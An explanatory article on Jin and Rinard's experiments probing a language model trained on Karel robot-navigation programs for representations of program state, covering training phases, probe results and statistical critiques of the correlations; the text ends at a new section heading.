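# Program semantics in language models trained on robot-navigation programs

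## What are the robot programs, and what does it mean to know what they do?

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained a language model from scratch on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. A language model is a statistical system that predicts text. Each training text showed where the robot started and finished, followed by a program that gets it from one to the other. The texts never showed the robot's states in between. Jin and Rinard then looked in the model's internal activity for these states, such as which way the robot faces after the third instruction. Their results bear on a long-running dispute over whether a system can learn what text means from text alone.

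Jin and Rinard report this work in three papers. Their preprint, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023, "the 2023 study"), reported the first experiments. They then rewrote the paper around a new training set and replaced the preprint with *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024, "the 2024 study"). *Latent Causal Probing* (2024, "the causal follow-up") redesigns the controls.

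### Karel and its five instructions

The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language. According to Stanford's *Introducing Karel the Robot*, Rich Pattis, then a graduate student, designed it in the 1970s to teach beginners to program without the complications of ordinary languages. Karel programs control a robot that stands on a grid, faces one of the four compass directions, and can walk, turn, and pick up or put down small objects. The full language has loops and if-then-else branches but no variables. *Neural Program Meta-Induction* (Devlin, Bunel and colleagues, 2017) brought Karel into machine learning as a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing systems. Each task consists of pairs of grids, one from before the program runs and one from after.

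Jin and Rinard cut the language down to five instructions and removed the loops and branches:

- `move` advances the robot one space in the direction it faces. If an obstacle is ahead, the robot stays where it is.
- `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate the robot 90 degrees on the spot.
- `putMarker` adds a marker to the robot's space, up to a limit of ten.
- `pickMarker` removes a marker from the robot's space, and has no effect if there are none.

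The world is an 8 by 8 grid containing the robot, markers, obstacles and empty spaces. The robot hides any markers underneath it, and hidden markers do not count when Jin and Rinard judge whether a program is correct.

In Stanford's classroom version of Karel, walking into a wall or picking up an object that is not there causes an error. In the reduced version, such an instruction does nothing, so every instruction has a definite result in every situation, and any string of the five instructions is a working program. The longest programs in the 2024 study's training set have ten instructions, and there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 9.8 million, different programs of that length. Because the reduced version has no loops, a program of ten instructions always takes exactly ten steps.

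To make a training text, Jin and Rinard generate a random program (the reference program) and five random starting grids, then run the program on each grid to get the finishing grid. The text begins with the five pairs of grids, which form the specification, and ends with the reference program. Each grid is written row by row, with one token (the unit of text that the model handles) for each space. The ten grids have 64 spaces each, so the specification takes up 640 tokens.

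More than one program usually satisfies a specification. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, call this "program aliasing" and point out that a system trained to reproduce the reference program is penalized for writing a different program that is equally correct. Aliasing is easy to find even among the reduced programs. A `turnLeft` followed immediately by a `turnRight` has no net effect, and swapping a `putMarker` with an adjacent `turnLeft` doesn't change the result. Jin and Rinard therefore count a program as correct if it takes all five starting grids to their finishing grids, whether or not it matches the reference program.

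### States, traces and semantics

The program state is the full grid, including the robot, after a given instruction has run. A program's trace is the sequence of program states it passes through as it runs on a starting grid. A specification contains five starting grids, so a program has five traces for each specification.

The table below shows the robot's positions for two programs side by side, `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` and `move, turnRight, move, turnLeft`. Both run on the same grid, with the robot facing north at the start and no obstacles nearby. Each position is an offset from the starting space, with steps east first and steps north second.

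| After instruction | `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` | `move, turnRight, move, turnLeft` |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0,0) north | (0,0) north |
| 1 | (0,0) east | (0,1) north |
| 2 | (1,0) east | (0,1) east |
| 3 | (1,0) north | (1,1) east |
| 4 | (1,1) north | (1,1) north |

Both programs leave the robot in the same place, facing the same way. In the 2023 study, Jin and Rinard use this pair as an example of two programs that are equivalent when nothing is in the way. The two traces still differ after each of the first three instructions, so the starting and finishing grids alone do not determine what happened in between.

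With an obstacle directly north of the starting space, the first program still ends at (1,1) because it never enters the blocked space. The second program's opening `move` fails, so the robot ends at (1,0). If one of the five starting grids has an obstacle there, the specification fits only one of the two programs. The correct choice depends on where the robot is when it tries to move, which is a fact about the trace.

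The semantics of a programming language are the rules that say how each instruction changes the program state. If *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the state before instruction *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the rules give the state after it:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = exec(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

Applying the rule repeatedly from the starting grid *s*<sub>0</sub> produces the trace. Computer scientists call rules of this form small-step semantics, after work by Gordon Plotkin in 1981, because they describe one step of execution at a time. A coarser description would give only the final grid for each starting grid, and under it the two programs in the table would be the same wherever no obstacle interferes.

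Jin and Rinard define the meaning of a program as the collection of all its traces. They do so partly for mathematical convenience, but they also cite teaching research that links novices' ability to trace a piece of code accurately to their ability to explain it. In this fairly narrow sense, knowing what a program does means having the right program state available at each point in the program. It doesn't include knowing what a person might want the program for, and randomly drawn programs have no such purpose.

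### Keeping only part of the state

A full program state contains a lot of information, and Jin and Rinard test for only a few features of it. The theoretical basis for this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 as a way to run a program on simplified values and still reach sound conclusions.

Their papers illustrate it with whole numbers. Replace each number by its sign, so that the only values left are −, 0 and +. Multiplication still works: −3 times 5 is −15, and a negative times a positive is a negative, so the signs alone give the right answer. Writing α for the replacement and ×<sup>α</sup> for multiplication of signs, the condition is

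α(*x* × *y*) = α(*x*) ×<sup>α</sup> α(*y*)

for all whole numbers *x* and *y*. It makes no difference whether one multiplies first and then simplifies, or simplifies first. Addition is less obliging. Both −3 + 5 and −5 + 3 add a negative to a positive, yet the results have opposite signs, and an honest calculation with signs can only answer "unknown".

Just as the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, the robot's new facing depends only on its old facing and the instruction. Only the two turning instructions change it. After any sequence of instructions, the facing is the starting facing plus the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, counted in quarter turns modulo four. The 2023 study probes for facing alone, and Jin and Rinard give this exactness as one reason for the choice: any representation of the full state must also contain the facing, so the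 test does not look for anything beyond the semantics.

In the 2024 study, Jin and Rinard test for three features that together make up the abstract state: the robot's offset from its starting space, its facing, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. The two added features, offset and obstacle, are harder to update than facing. How a `move` changes the offset depends on the robot's facing and whether the path is clear. After a turn, whether an obstacle is ahead depends on the layout of the grid, which the abstract state leaves out. Tracking all three features reliably therefore requires the starting grid as well as the instructions.

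### Language models and probes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of these predictions:

P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · P(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) · … · P(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, about 350 million in this case, so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probability. This is called next-token prediction, and the text is the model's only source of feedback. To generate text, one picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. Here the model receives a specification and continues it with a program.

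Jin and Rinard's model had no earlier training on English or ordinary code, so it has no other knowledge to draw on. In the 2023 study, they also gave each instruction and grid symbol its own special token, whose numerical encoding the model had to learn from scratch. To the model, `turnRight` is an arbitrary symbol with no connection to the English words "turn" and "right".

Still, predicting the next token might lead a model to represent program states. In the causal follow-up, Jin and Rinard describe the middle states as latent variables, which help explain how the text came about but never appear in it. Suppose the robot is one space short of its final position and faces the right way, with one instruction left to write. That instruction is probably `move`. A model that represented the robot's position could predict this, and so would do better in training. Experiments are needed to tell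 whether ordinary training produces such a model or one that relies on cruder patterns in the text.

The experiment requires examining the model's hidden activations. These are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token, one per layer, before it produces a prediction. Jin and Rinard average the lists over the layers to get a single list of 1,024 numbers, called the model state. No one designs these numbers to stand for anything, and inspecting them by eye reveals very little.

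A probing classifier, or probe, is a small separate program that learns to predict a chosen feature from the model state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the state's 1,024 numbers for each possible answer, such as north, south, east and west, and picks the answer with the highest sum. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers while leaving the language model unchanged, then measure its accuracy on new examples. For Karel, they get the known answers by running the robot program. If the model state contained no information about which way the robot faces, a probe choosing among four equally common directions would be right about 25% of the time.

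High accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe is trained directly on the feature and the language model is not. A capable probe could itself work out the robot's direction from cruder information in the model state. As Jin and Rinard note, John Hewitt and Percy Liang found in 2019 that on certain tasks probes predicted randomised labels about as well as real ones. Much of the work in all three papers goes into separating what the model represents from what the probe has learned.

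### The hypothesis under test

In the 2024 study, Jin and Rinard try to refute what they call their main hypothesis, that language models of code trained only on next-token prediction "do not model the formal semantics of the underlying programming language". The 2023 study had tested two broader claims, that such models can only repeat surface-level statistical correlations from their training text and that they cannot assign meaning to text. The later hypothesis is easier to test because formal semantics have an exact definition, while "meaning" in general does not. Because it covers a whole class of models, one clear counterexample would refute it, even in a toy language, but would not show how many other models resemble the counterexample.

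The hypothesis had some support when Jin and Rinard began. *Show Your Work* (2021) argued that language models could write code to some extent but did not seem to represent its semantics accurately, because they could not predict the result of running it. Jacob Austin and colleagues had reached a similar view that year with a model of 137 billion parameters. Jin and Rinard report in the 2023 study that this model solved about 60% of its programming tasks in at least one of 80 attempts, but predicted a program's output correctly only 29% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the model had 80 attempts at each task and only one at each prediction. Output prediction also tests only what a model writes when asked, and a model could represent program states while writing a program without being able to report them.

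By contrast, Shin, Polosukhin and Song conjectured in *Improving Neural Program Synthesis with Inferred Execution Traces* (2018) that any system able to write programs must reason internally about what the instructions do, but they did not look inside a system to check.

Several earlier Karel systems had help with execution. Shin and colleagues trained theirs on traces of the robot's actions and used a real Karel interpreter to supply the grid after each action. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, used neither the interpreter nor the intermediate states, but added a learned executor, a component that estimates the effect of the program so far. On the full language, their system solved 83.7% of test tasks, against 77.1% for the system of Bunel and colleagues, which used no execution information. Jin and Rinard gave their model neither traces nor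 an executor. It is an off-the-shelf Transformer, the standard design for language models, with no part designed to store the robot's position.

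## How was the model trained, and how did its programs improve?

### The training text

For the 2024 study, Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and made one training text from each. Every text opens with five pairs of grids, and the robot's token in each grid shows where the robot is and which way it faces.

The text therefore gives the robot's position only before the first instruction and after the last. A six-instruction program passes through five intermediate states on each of the five grids, so the text omits 25 states. For a ten-instruction program, it omits 45. Because every program has at least six instructions, no final grid shows the result of running fewer, which matters later for testing whether the model only recalls states from its training data.

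Instructions make up less than 2% of the text the model learns to predict, and grids make up nearly all the rest. The starting grids are random, so the model can learn little about them. The finishing grids are more predictable, because each one depends on its starting grid and on a program that the earlier pairs of grids give clues about. In the 2023 study, Jin and Rinard found that the model predicted each successive finishing grid better than the one before. They take this as a sign that it had learned program induction, which means predicting what an unseen program will do from examples of its behavior. If so, training favors some knowledge of what programs do even before the first instruction appears in the text.

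### The model and the training run

The model uses the CodeGen architecture, a Transformer design for models that write code. *CodeGen* (2022) describes four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Jin and Rinard used the smallest. It has 20 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head works with 64 numbers, so the model state has 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, more than enough for a whole specification and its program.

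Jin and Rinard reused only the architecture of an existing model and started training from random weights. They trained on 76,000 batches of 32,768 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens in total, nearly six passes over the training set. Training took about eight days on one NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip.

### Measuring correctness

Jin and Rinard tested the model on 10,000 new specifications, which they made from random programs of one to ten instructions. The model continued each specification by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token. They restricted the choice to program tokens, so the output was always a well-formed program. Generative accuracy, the percentage of test specifications for which this program was correct, reached 92.4% by the end of training.

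The test set contains 6,473 different reference programs. Drawing 1,000 programs of each length would give almost exactly that number, since there are only five possible programs of one instruction and 25 of two, so short programs would repeat. About half of the test specifications therefore probably come from programs shorter than any in the training set. High accuracy on the test set does not by itself show that the model can write short programs, because it could solve these specifications with longer ones, for example by adding a `turnLeft` and a `turnRight` that cancel out.

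### Three phases of training

Besides accuracy, Jin and Rinard tracked how many different programs the model wrote over the test set, and its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model assigns probability P to a sequence of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = P<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases because these measures changed at different times.

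The paper calls the first half of training the babbling phase, when the model's programs are often highly repetitive. The model's perplexity on the reference programs stops improving around 20% of the way through. At about that point, the model writes the same program for every specification, which is nine `pickMarker` instructions in a row.

Accuracy in this phase stays at around 10% even though the model ignores the specification, because nine `pickMarker` instructions are sometimes a correct answer. They never move or turn the robot, and the robot hides the markers underneath it, so the grid looks the same before and after. The program is correct whenever the reference program also leaves the grid looking the same. Two of the five one-instruction programs do this (`putMarker` and `pickMarker`), and so do six of the 25 two-instruction programs. If every length from one to ten is equally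 common, such programs make up about 12% of the test set.

Other Transformers also produce repetitive output before a sudden improvement. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained very small Transformers on tasks such as adding neighboring numbers in a list. Early in training, about 80% of the output tokens were identical to the token after them, and performance stayed poor before jumping. During this plateau, the model was gradually learning which earlier tokens to draw on. Artificially strengthening the correct attention pattern shortened the plateau. Gopalani and Hu saw the same kind of repetition early in the training of two larger language models, Pythia and OLMo. Perhaps the Karel model spent its babbling phase learning which of the 640 grid tokens to attend to, though nobody has tested this.

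Between 50% and 75% of the way through training, the Karel model's programs become much more varied and its perplexity on the reference programs falls, but accuracy rises only from 10% to 25%. Jin and Rinard call this phase syntax acquisition. The name is a little misleading, because the restricted decoding prevents grammatical mistakes at every stage. The model is learning something closer to the overall look of the training programs.

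In the last quarter of training, called semantics acquisition, the model's accuracy at producing programs that match the specification climbs from 25% to over 90%, while the number of different programs it produces stays roughly constant. Perplexity on the reference programs keeps improving at the same rate as before, and the accuracy of the probes also rises.

How sharp the last phase looks depends partly on how accuracy is measured. A program is usually wrong if any one of its instructions is wrong. If the model has an independent 84% chance of getting each instruction right, it gets an eight-instruction program right about 25% of the time. At 99% per instruction, that rises to about 92%. Real instructions are not independent, and a specification can have several correct programs, but the example shows how steady progress on single instructions could look like a sudden jump in generative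 accuracy. The three phases also come from a single training run, so it is unclear whether another run would have the same boundaries.

### How the 2023 set-up differed

The 2023 study used the same architecture and a similar amount of computing time, but a different training set.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Instructions per training program | 1 to 8 (average 2.5) | 6 to 10 |
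| Passes over the training set | about 1.5 | about 6 |
| Test specifications | 5,000, from programs of 1 to 8 instructions | 10,000, from programs of 1 to 10 instructions |
| Tokens allowed in the output | any | program tokens only |
| Features probed | facing | offset, facing, obstacle ahead |
| Final generative accuracy | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Accuracy was higher in 2023, but the test was easier in one important respect, because Jin and Rinard's program generator at the time strongly favored short programs. Of the 5,000 test specifications, 2,551 came from programs with a single instruction, and the model solved all of these. Its accuracy fell gradually with length, to 85.6% for programs of eight instructions, of which there were only 32. (Weighted by the number of programs of each length, these accuracies average about 99%, which does not match the overall figure of 96.4%.) The task was harder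 in another respect, because the 2023 model had to produce well-formed programs without any restriction on its output.

The MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* reports training on "over 1 million random puzzles" and a final accuracy of 92.4%. The accuracy is from the 2024 study, which has a training set of 500,000 programs. The puzzle count may be from the 2023 study.

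### Did the model copy its training programs?

The model's accuracy is very unlikely to have risen because it got better at reproducing memorized answers. The starting grids are random, so a test specification is very unlikely to have appeared in training. The model also had not seen most of the possible programs of ten instructions, the longest length. If the five lengths are equally common in the 2024 training set, it contains about 100,000 programs of that length, roughly 1% of all possible ones.

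Jin and Rinard give two reasons to doubt a subtler version of the explanation, in which the model writes correct programs just by imitating the statistical patterns of the training programs. The first is that the model predicts the reference programs rather poorly. Throughout training, its perplexity on them stays above its perplexity on its own programs by a steady margin. They accept that some gap is natural, since greedy decoding always picks the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. But they take the constant size of the gap to mean that the model underfits the training programs, or fails to capture their patterns fully, even while it writes more and more correct ones. They had seen a similarly poor fit in the 2023 study, and attributed it to the many instructions that have no effect in random programs.

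This gap is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because even a perfect imitator would show one. Suppose that, given a specification and the program so far, the next instruction in the reference program is `move` 70% of the time and `putMarker` 30% of the time. A model that has learned these odds exactly has a perplexity of about 1.84 on the reference programs at this point. Greedy decoding always picks `move`, so the perplexity on the model's own choice is only 1.43. No model can do better on the reference programs, because the specification does not determine which of several equivalent programs the random generator produced. The gap would count against imitation only if it were larger than this randomness explains, and Jin and Rinard do not separate the part due to randomness from the rest.

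Their second reason is that the model's programs are shorter than the reference programs. In the 2023 study, the reference programs had a mean length of about 2.5 instructions and the model's programs about 1.6. Half of the reference programs had only one instruction and could not get any shorter, so all the shortening came from the other half. Those averaged about four instructions, and the model must have solved the same specifications with about 2.2 on average, or fewer. The 2024 model was given specifications from reference programs of six to ten instructions, and it also wrote shorter programs on average. Its programs became more accurate even as their lengths moved away from those in the training set.

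Jin and Rinard give an example in which the model's program is two instructions shorter than the reference program. They show that the programs are equivalent by swapping a `putMarker` with the `turnLeft` next to it, removing the `turnLeft` and `turnRight` that are then adjacent, and replacing `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move` with `move, turnRight, move, turnLeft`. The last step is valid because none of the five starting grids has an obstacle in the way. The model was given only the grids, not the reference program, and it generated a program that fits them without carrying out this proof. Nothing in the training procedure indicates that two different programs can do the same thing.

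Greedy decoding also accounts for some of the shortening, as Jin and Rinard acknowledge. There are five times as many possible ten-instruction programs as nine-instruction ones, so if both lengths are equally common in the training set, any particular nine-instruction program is five times as likely to appear there as any particular ten-instruction program. When a short and a long program both fit a specification, the short one is usually more likely to be the right one. Even a model that matched the training data perfectly would tend to write short programs if it always chose the likeliest one. Some instructions are also easy to leave out, such as a marker instruction at the very end of a program, which has no visible effect because the robot is standing on the marker.

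To favor the shortest correct program, a model needs some way of telling which short programs are correct for grids it has never seen. Imitating patterns in program text can't easily provide this, because those patterns alone don't contain the information. Programs that are both short and correct are therefore better evidence than either length or perplexity alone. This evidence is still indirect, because it comes entirely from what the model writes and doesn't show how the model produces it.

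The statistics of the training set affected the 2023 model, which never wrote a program of exactly three instructions. Whenever it would have, it added a `putMarker` at the end, which has no visible effect. The program generator produces about twice as many four-instruction programs as three-instruction ones, and the model may have learned this imbalance along with what the instructions do.

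## Can the robot's position and facing be read from the model's internal state?

In the 2024 study, Jin and Rinard looked for more direct evidence than the model's programs provide. They recorded the model's hidden activations as it wrote, then trained probes to use these activations to predict the three features of the abstract state. By the end of training, the best probe reached a combined score of 82.3%.

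### Pairing activations with program states

Jin and Rinard took a snapshot every 4,000 training steps, or about every 5% of the run. At each snapshot, they gave the model specifications and let it write a program for each one by greedy decoding. Let *m*<sub>*i*</sub> be the hidden activations from which the model picks its *i*-th instruction *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the program state after that instruction. Each instruction then takes three steps:

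*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = LM(inputs, outputs, *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = greedy(head(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>))

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = exec(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

The model computes new activations from the grids in the specification and its earlier activations. Its output layer (the "head") converts these into a probability for each instruction, and greedy decoding takes the most likely one. An ordinary interpreter then runs the instruction on each of the five grids, but the model never receives the result. Jin and Rinard save *m*<sub>*i*</sub> and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> as a pair, and the loop continues until the model ends the program or has written 14 instructions. They keep the pairs from incorrect programs too, since a program that misses its target still passes through definite states.

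The task is a little harder than it sounds because the activations at each point are paired with the state after the next instruction, which the model has not yet written. Suppose the robot starts out facing north, and the model has written `turnRight` and is about to write `move`. The probe must predict the state after the `move`, when the robot is one space to the east. The activations should contain the information it needs, because greedy decoding is deterministic and the choice of `move` follows from them. Still, a probe with one hidden layer scored 83.6% on the state before the next instruction and only 79.1% on the state after it.

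Jin and Rinard average the activations over the layers to get the model state. They repeat the whole procedure for specifications from the training set and from the test set. They train the probes on 100,000 traces from the training set and score them on traces from the test set, so a probe cannot do well by memorizing particular grids. They train new probes for each snapshot.

### Three probes and one score

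The first probe is linear. The second has a hidden layer that computes 256 weighted sums of the model state's 1,024 numbers, rescales them and sets any negative results to zero. The probe then computes its answer from these 256 values. The third probe adds another hidden layer, with 1,024 values. Each hidden layer has about 262,000 adjustable weights, so the second and third probes are small compared with the 350-million-parameter model but far from trivial.

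A probe with a hidden layer can combine information in ways that a linear probe cannot. Suppose the model state contained the robot's starting facing and, separately, the net number of quarter turns so far. A robot that started facing north and turned right once faces east, but one that started facing east and turned right once faces south. A linear probe can only add separate contributions from the starting facing and the turns, so it will get some combinations wrong, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can learn all of them.

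To summarize a probe's accuracy on the three features, Jin and Rinard use the geometric mean, which they call semantic content:

semantic content = (facing × offset × obstacle)<sup>1/3</sup>

If a probe were right about facing 60% of the time, the offset 70% and obstacles 80%, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) would be about 69.5%, close to the ordinary average of 70%. The two means differ more when the accuracies are more uneven. Accuracies of 20%, 90% and 100% also average 70%, but their geometric mean is only about 56.5%.

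The table shows the final scores for the current state. The last column gives each score cubed, which is the share of cases in which the probe would get all three features right if its errors on them were independent.

| Probe | Semantic content | All three features right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 25% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 49% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 56% |

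The true shares are probably higher, because errors tend to occur together. For example, a probe that predicts the wrong facing before a `move` is likely to predict the wrong offset after it. Even so, a score of 82.3% does not mean the probe recovers the whole abstract state 82.3% of the time.

The first hidden layer adds about 16 points and the second only about three. Undertrained probes probably don't explain the gap, since Jin and Rinard tuned the training until each probe was at or near its best performance. Much of the information is therefore in a form that weighted sums alone cannot use. The model may encode the robot's state in a complicated way, or it may store only the information needed to compute the state, which the probe then computes. Jin and Rinard try to separate these two explanations through experiments with altered instructions.

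### High scores from a model that writes one program

During the babbling phase of training, semantic content was high at times but very noisy. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the lack of variety in the model's programs, which leaves the probe with very little to learn.

The extreme case is the stage at which the model outputs nine `pickMarker` instructions for every specification. The robot never moves, so a probe that always predicts an offset of zero is right 100% of the time. Suppose the probe also picks the facing at random, which is right 25% of the time, and always predicts that the way is clear, which is right in, say, 70% of cases. Its semantic content is the cube root of 100 × 25 × 70, or about 56%. This probe doesn't use the model state, yet it comes within about seven points of the linear probe's final score. A real probe could do better by detecting the robot's starting direction,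 which is in the specification and never changes under this program.

This advantage disappeared in the syntax acquisition phase as the model's programs became more varied, and the scores of all three probes fell to their lowest point. The scores then rose steadily through the last quarter of training, while the model was learning to write correct programs. The variety of the programs stayed roughly constant during this period, so the rise is much more informative than the early scores.

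The comparison between snapshots is still imperfect, because each snapshot's probes are applied to the programs the model was writing at that time. During training, the model's programs became shorter than the reference programs, and the probes read the robot's offset more accurately near the start of a program than later on. Some of the rise could therefore come from the programs becoming easier to probe.

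### Does semantic content rise with accuracy?

Over the second half of training, semantic content and generative accuracy rose together. Jin and Rinard measure the strength of this relationship with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. R² is 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.821 for the probe with two, all with p-values below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the measurements were independent and the two quantities were unrelated.

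The 2023 study found an even closer match between the probe's accuracy and the model's ability to write correct programs. Jin and Rinard used only a linear probe, and it predicted only the robot's facing in each of the five grids. Its accuracy started at 25%, the level of random guessing, and rose significantly during training. Across snapshots taken every 2,000 steps of the 64,000-step run, R² was 0.968. Jin and Rinard concluded that the model's ability to write correct programs is "almost completely explained by the semantic content" of its hidden layers.

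This conclusion is too strong. One problem is the number of measurements. The 2024 study does not state how many snapshots its correlations use, but its other results give the number away. For a straight-line fit to *n* points, the p-value depends only on *n* and R², through the test statistic *t*:

*t*² = R² / (1 − R²) × (*n* − 2)

Two of the results Jin and Rinard report are consistent with regressions on nine snapshots. The first, from one of the experiments with altered instructions, is an R² of 0.527 with a p-value of 0.027. If *n* is 9, then *t*² = (0.527 / 0.473) × 7 ≈ 7.80, so *t* ≈ 2.79, which gives the published p-value. Eight snapshots would give 0.041 and ten would give 0.017. The second result, an R² of 0.447 with a p-value of 0.049, also fits nine. There are exactly nine snapshots from step 44,000 to the last one at step 76,000.

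The nine measurements come from successive snapshots of a single network. Each snapshot starts from the weights of the one before, so the measurements are not independent and the p-values are too small. Nine independent measurements can be enough to establish a strong correlation.

The more serious problem is that any two quantities that rise or fall together over the same period will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The statistician Udny Yule gave an example in 1926, which *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reanalyzes. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales fell, and so did the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England. Their correlation was 0.9512, which gives an R² of 0.905, almost identical to the linear probe's 0.904. A more sophisticated measure of correlation does not necessarily help. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between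 independent random walks* (2026) finds that the problem persists with distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

Probe accuracy could rise with program accuracy even if the model did not track the robot. If a program is correct, its last state matches a finishing grid in the specification the model was given. A probe that detected traces of the finishing grids would therefore predict more of these last states correctly as the model wrote more correct programs. The effect could be large in the 2023 study, where the final model's programs averaged about 1.6 instructions. Each program has one last state, so last states made up more than 60% of the states probed at the end of training.

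Another experiment in the 2024 study helps to rule this out. Jin and Rinard replaced all the finishing grids with empty ones and fed the reference programs through the model instead of letting it write its own. This meant that the probes were tested on the same programs at every snapshot, without any information from the finishing grids. Final scores for the current state were lower, between 54.6% and 63.8%, but their correlation with the model's usual generative accuracy remained strong, with R² values of 0.859, 0.824 and 0.676. Neither easier programs nor the finishing grids can therefore fully account for the original correlation, although the upward trend common to both measures still could.

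A recent study of other language models shows that a correlation over training can reveal little about individual outputs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested public snapshots of Pythia models. Each prompt assigned tasks to six named items, added some distracting text and asked for the task of one item. The table gives results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from their counts over 400 prompts per snapshot.

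| Training step | Model's answer is right | Probe is right when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 51.0% |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 82.7% |

The two columns rise together over training, with an R² of 0.97, although this means little with only four snapshots. By the end of training, the probe finds the right answer in most of the cases where the model gives a wrong one, so the model may not give the right answer to a prompt even when a probe can read it.

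Jin and Rinard could run the same kind of check on Karel, since their data include incorrect programs. If the model relies on the robot's state to choose instructions, the probes should do better on correct programs than on incorrect ones of the same length from the same snapshot. Comparing changes between consecutive snapshots, rather than levels, would remove much of the shared trend but would leave only eight data points. Several training runs from different random starting weights would be better still, because they would provide independent measurements. The 2024 study reports none of these analyses.

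### What averaging over the layers hides

The model processes each token through 20 layers in turn. Averaging across the layers discards their order, so the scores don't show where in the network the information about the robot appears or whether it builds up gradually.

Probing each layer separately can reveal differences that an average across layers would hide. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer on move lists from the board game Othello and used probes to read the contents of each square. With a nonlinear probe, the error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. The model seems to compute the board state over several layers and to represent it less accessibly in the last.

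Such patterns can also help identify the method a model uses. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes several procedures a Transformer could use to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Each procedure would produce a different layer-by-layer pattern of probe results. Averaging the activations removes this evidence.

Averaging the layers could also raise or lower the scores. If one layer encodes "facing north" with a positive number and another encodes it with a negative number in the same place, the two partly cancel and the probe misses information that the model has. But one layer might hold the starting direction and another the number of turns. The average contains both, so the probe can combine them even if the model never does. Jin and Rinard do not give single-layer scores that would show which effect is larger, and they average the layers in the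 same way in the causal follow-up.

How the scores change over training can also depend on the layer. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily, to about 32 percentage points. An average across layers combines these different trends, so its correlation with generative accuracy may not hold for any particular layer.

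### The missing baseline

A network with random weights transforms its input but keeps much of the information in it, and a trained probe can often recover some of that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes do surprisingly well on such networks, and concludes that probe accuracy alone does not show what a representation encodes.

Li and colleagues' Othello study measured how large this effect can be. Always guessing that a square is empty gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes had an error rate of 26.7% on an untrained network and 20.4% on a trained one, so most of the improvement over guessing required no training of the network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. Only the comparison with the untrained network shows that the nonlinear result is far stronger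 evidence than the linear one.

Neither the 2024 study nor the causal follow-up reports a score like this for Karel. The closest result is in the 2023 study, where Jin and Rinard describe the linear probe's accuracy on facing as random at initialization. This suggests that the untrained network contributed little to that probe's accuracy on facing. But the 2023 model could write any token, and Jin and Rinard excluded programs that were not well formed. An untrained model would hardly ever write a well-formed program, so the starting score may be based on very few examples or may have been measured shortly after training began. The score also doesn't cover the offset, obstacles or probes with hidden layers.

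If the 2024 procedure were run on an untrained model, the model would probably write highly repetitive programs, which would inflate its scores as in the babbling phase. A fairer test would feed the same varied reference programs through an untrained model and the final one, then train the same three probes on both.

Until someone does this, the best substitute is an earlier stage of the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely compare their findings against randomized networks, lists partially trained models among the useful alternatives. The model at its low point in the syntax acquisition phase can serve as one, since it was already writing varied programs but solved at most a quarter of the specifications. The rise from there to the final scores is good evidence that later training made the robot's state easier to read,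 but it does not show how much of the low-point score an untrained network would also have reached.

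## Does the model represent states its program has not reached yet?

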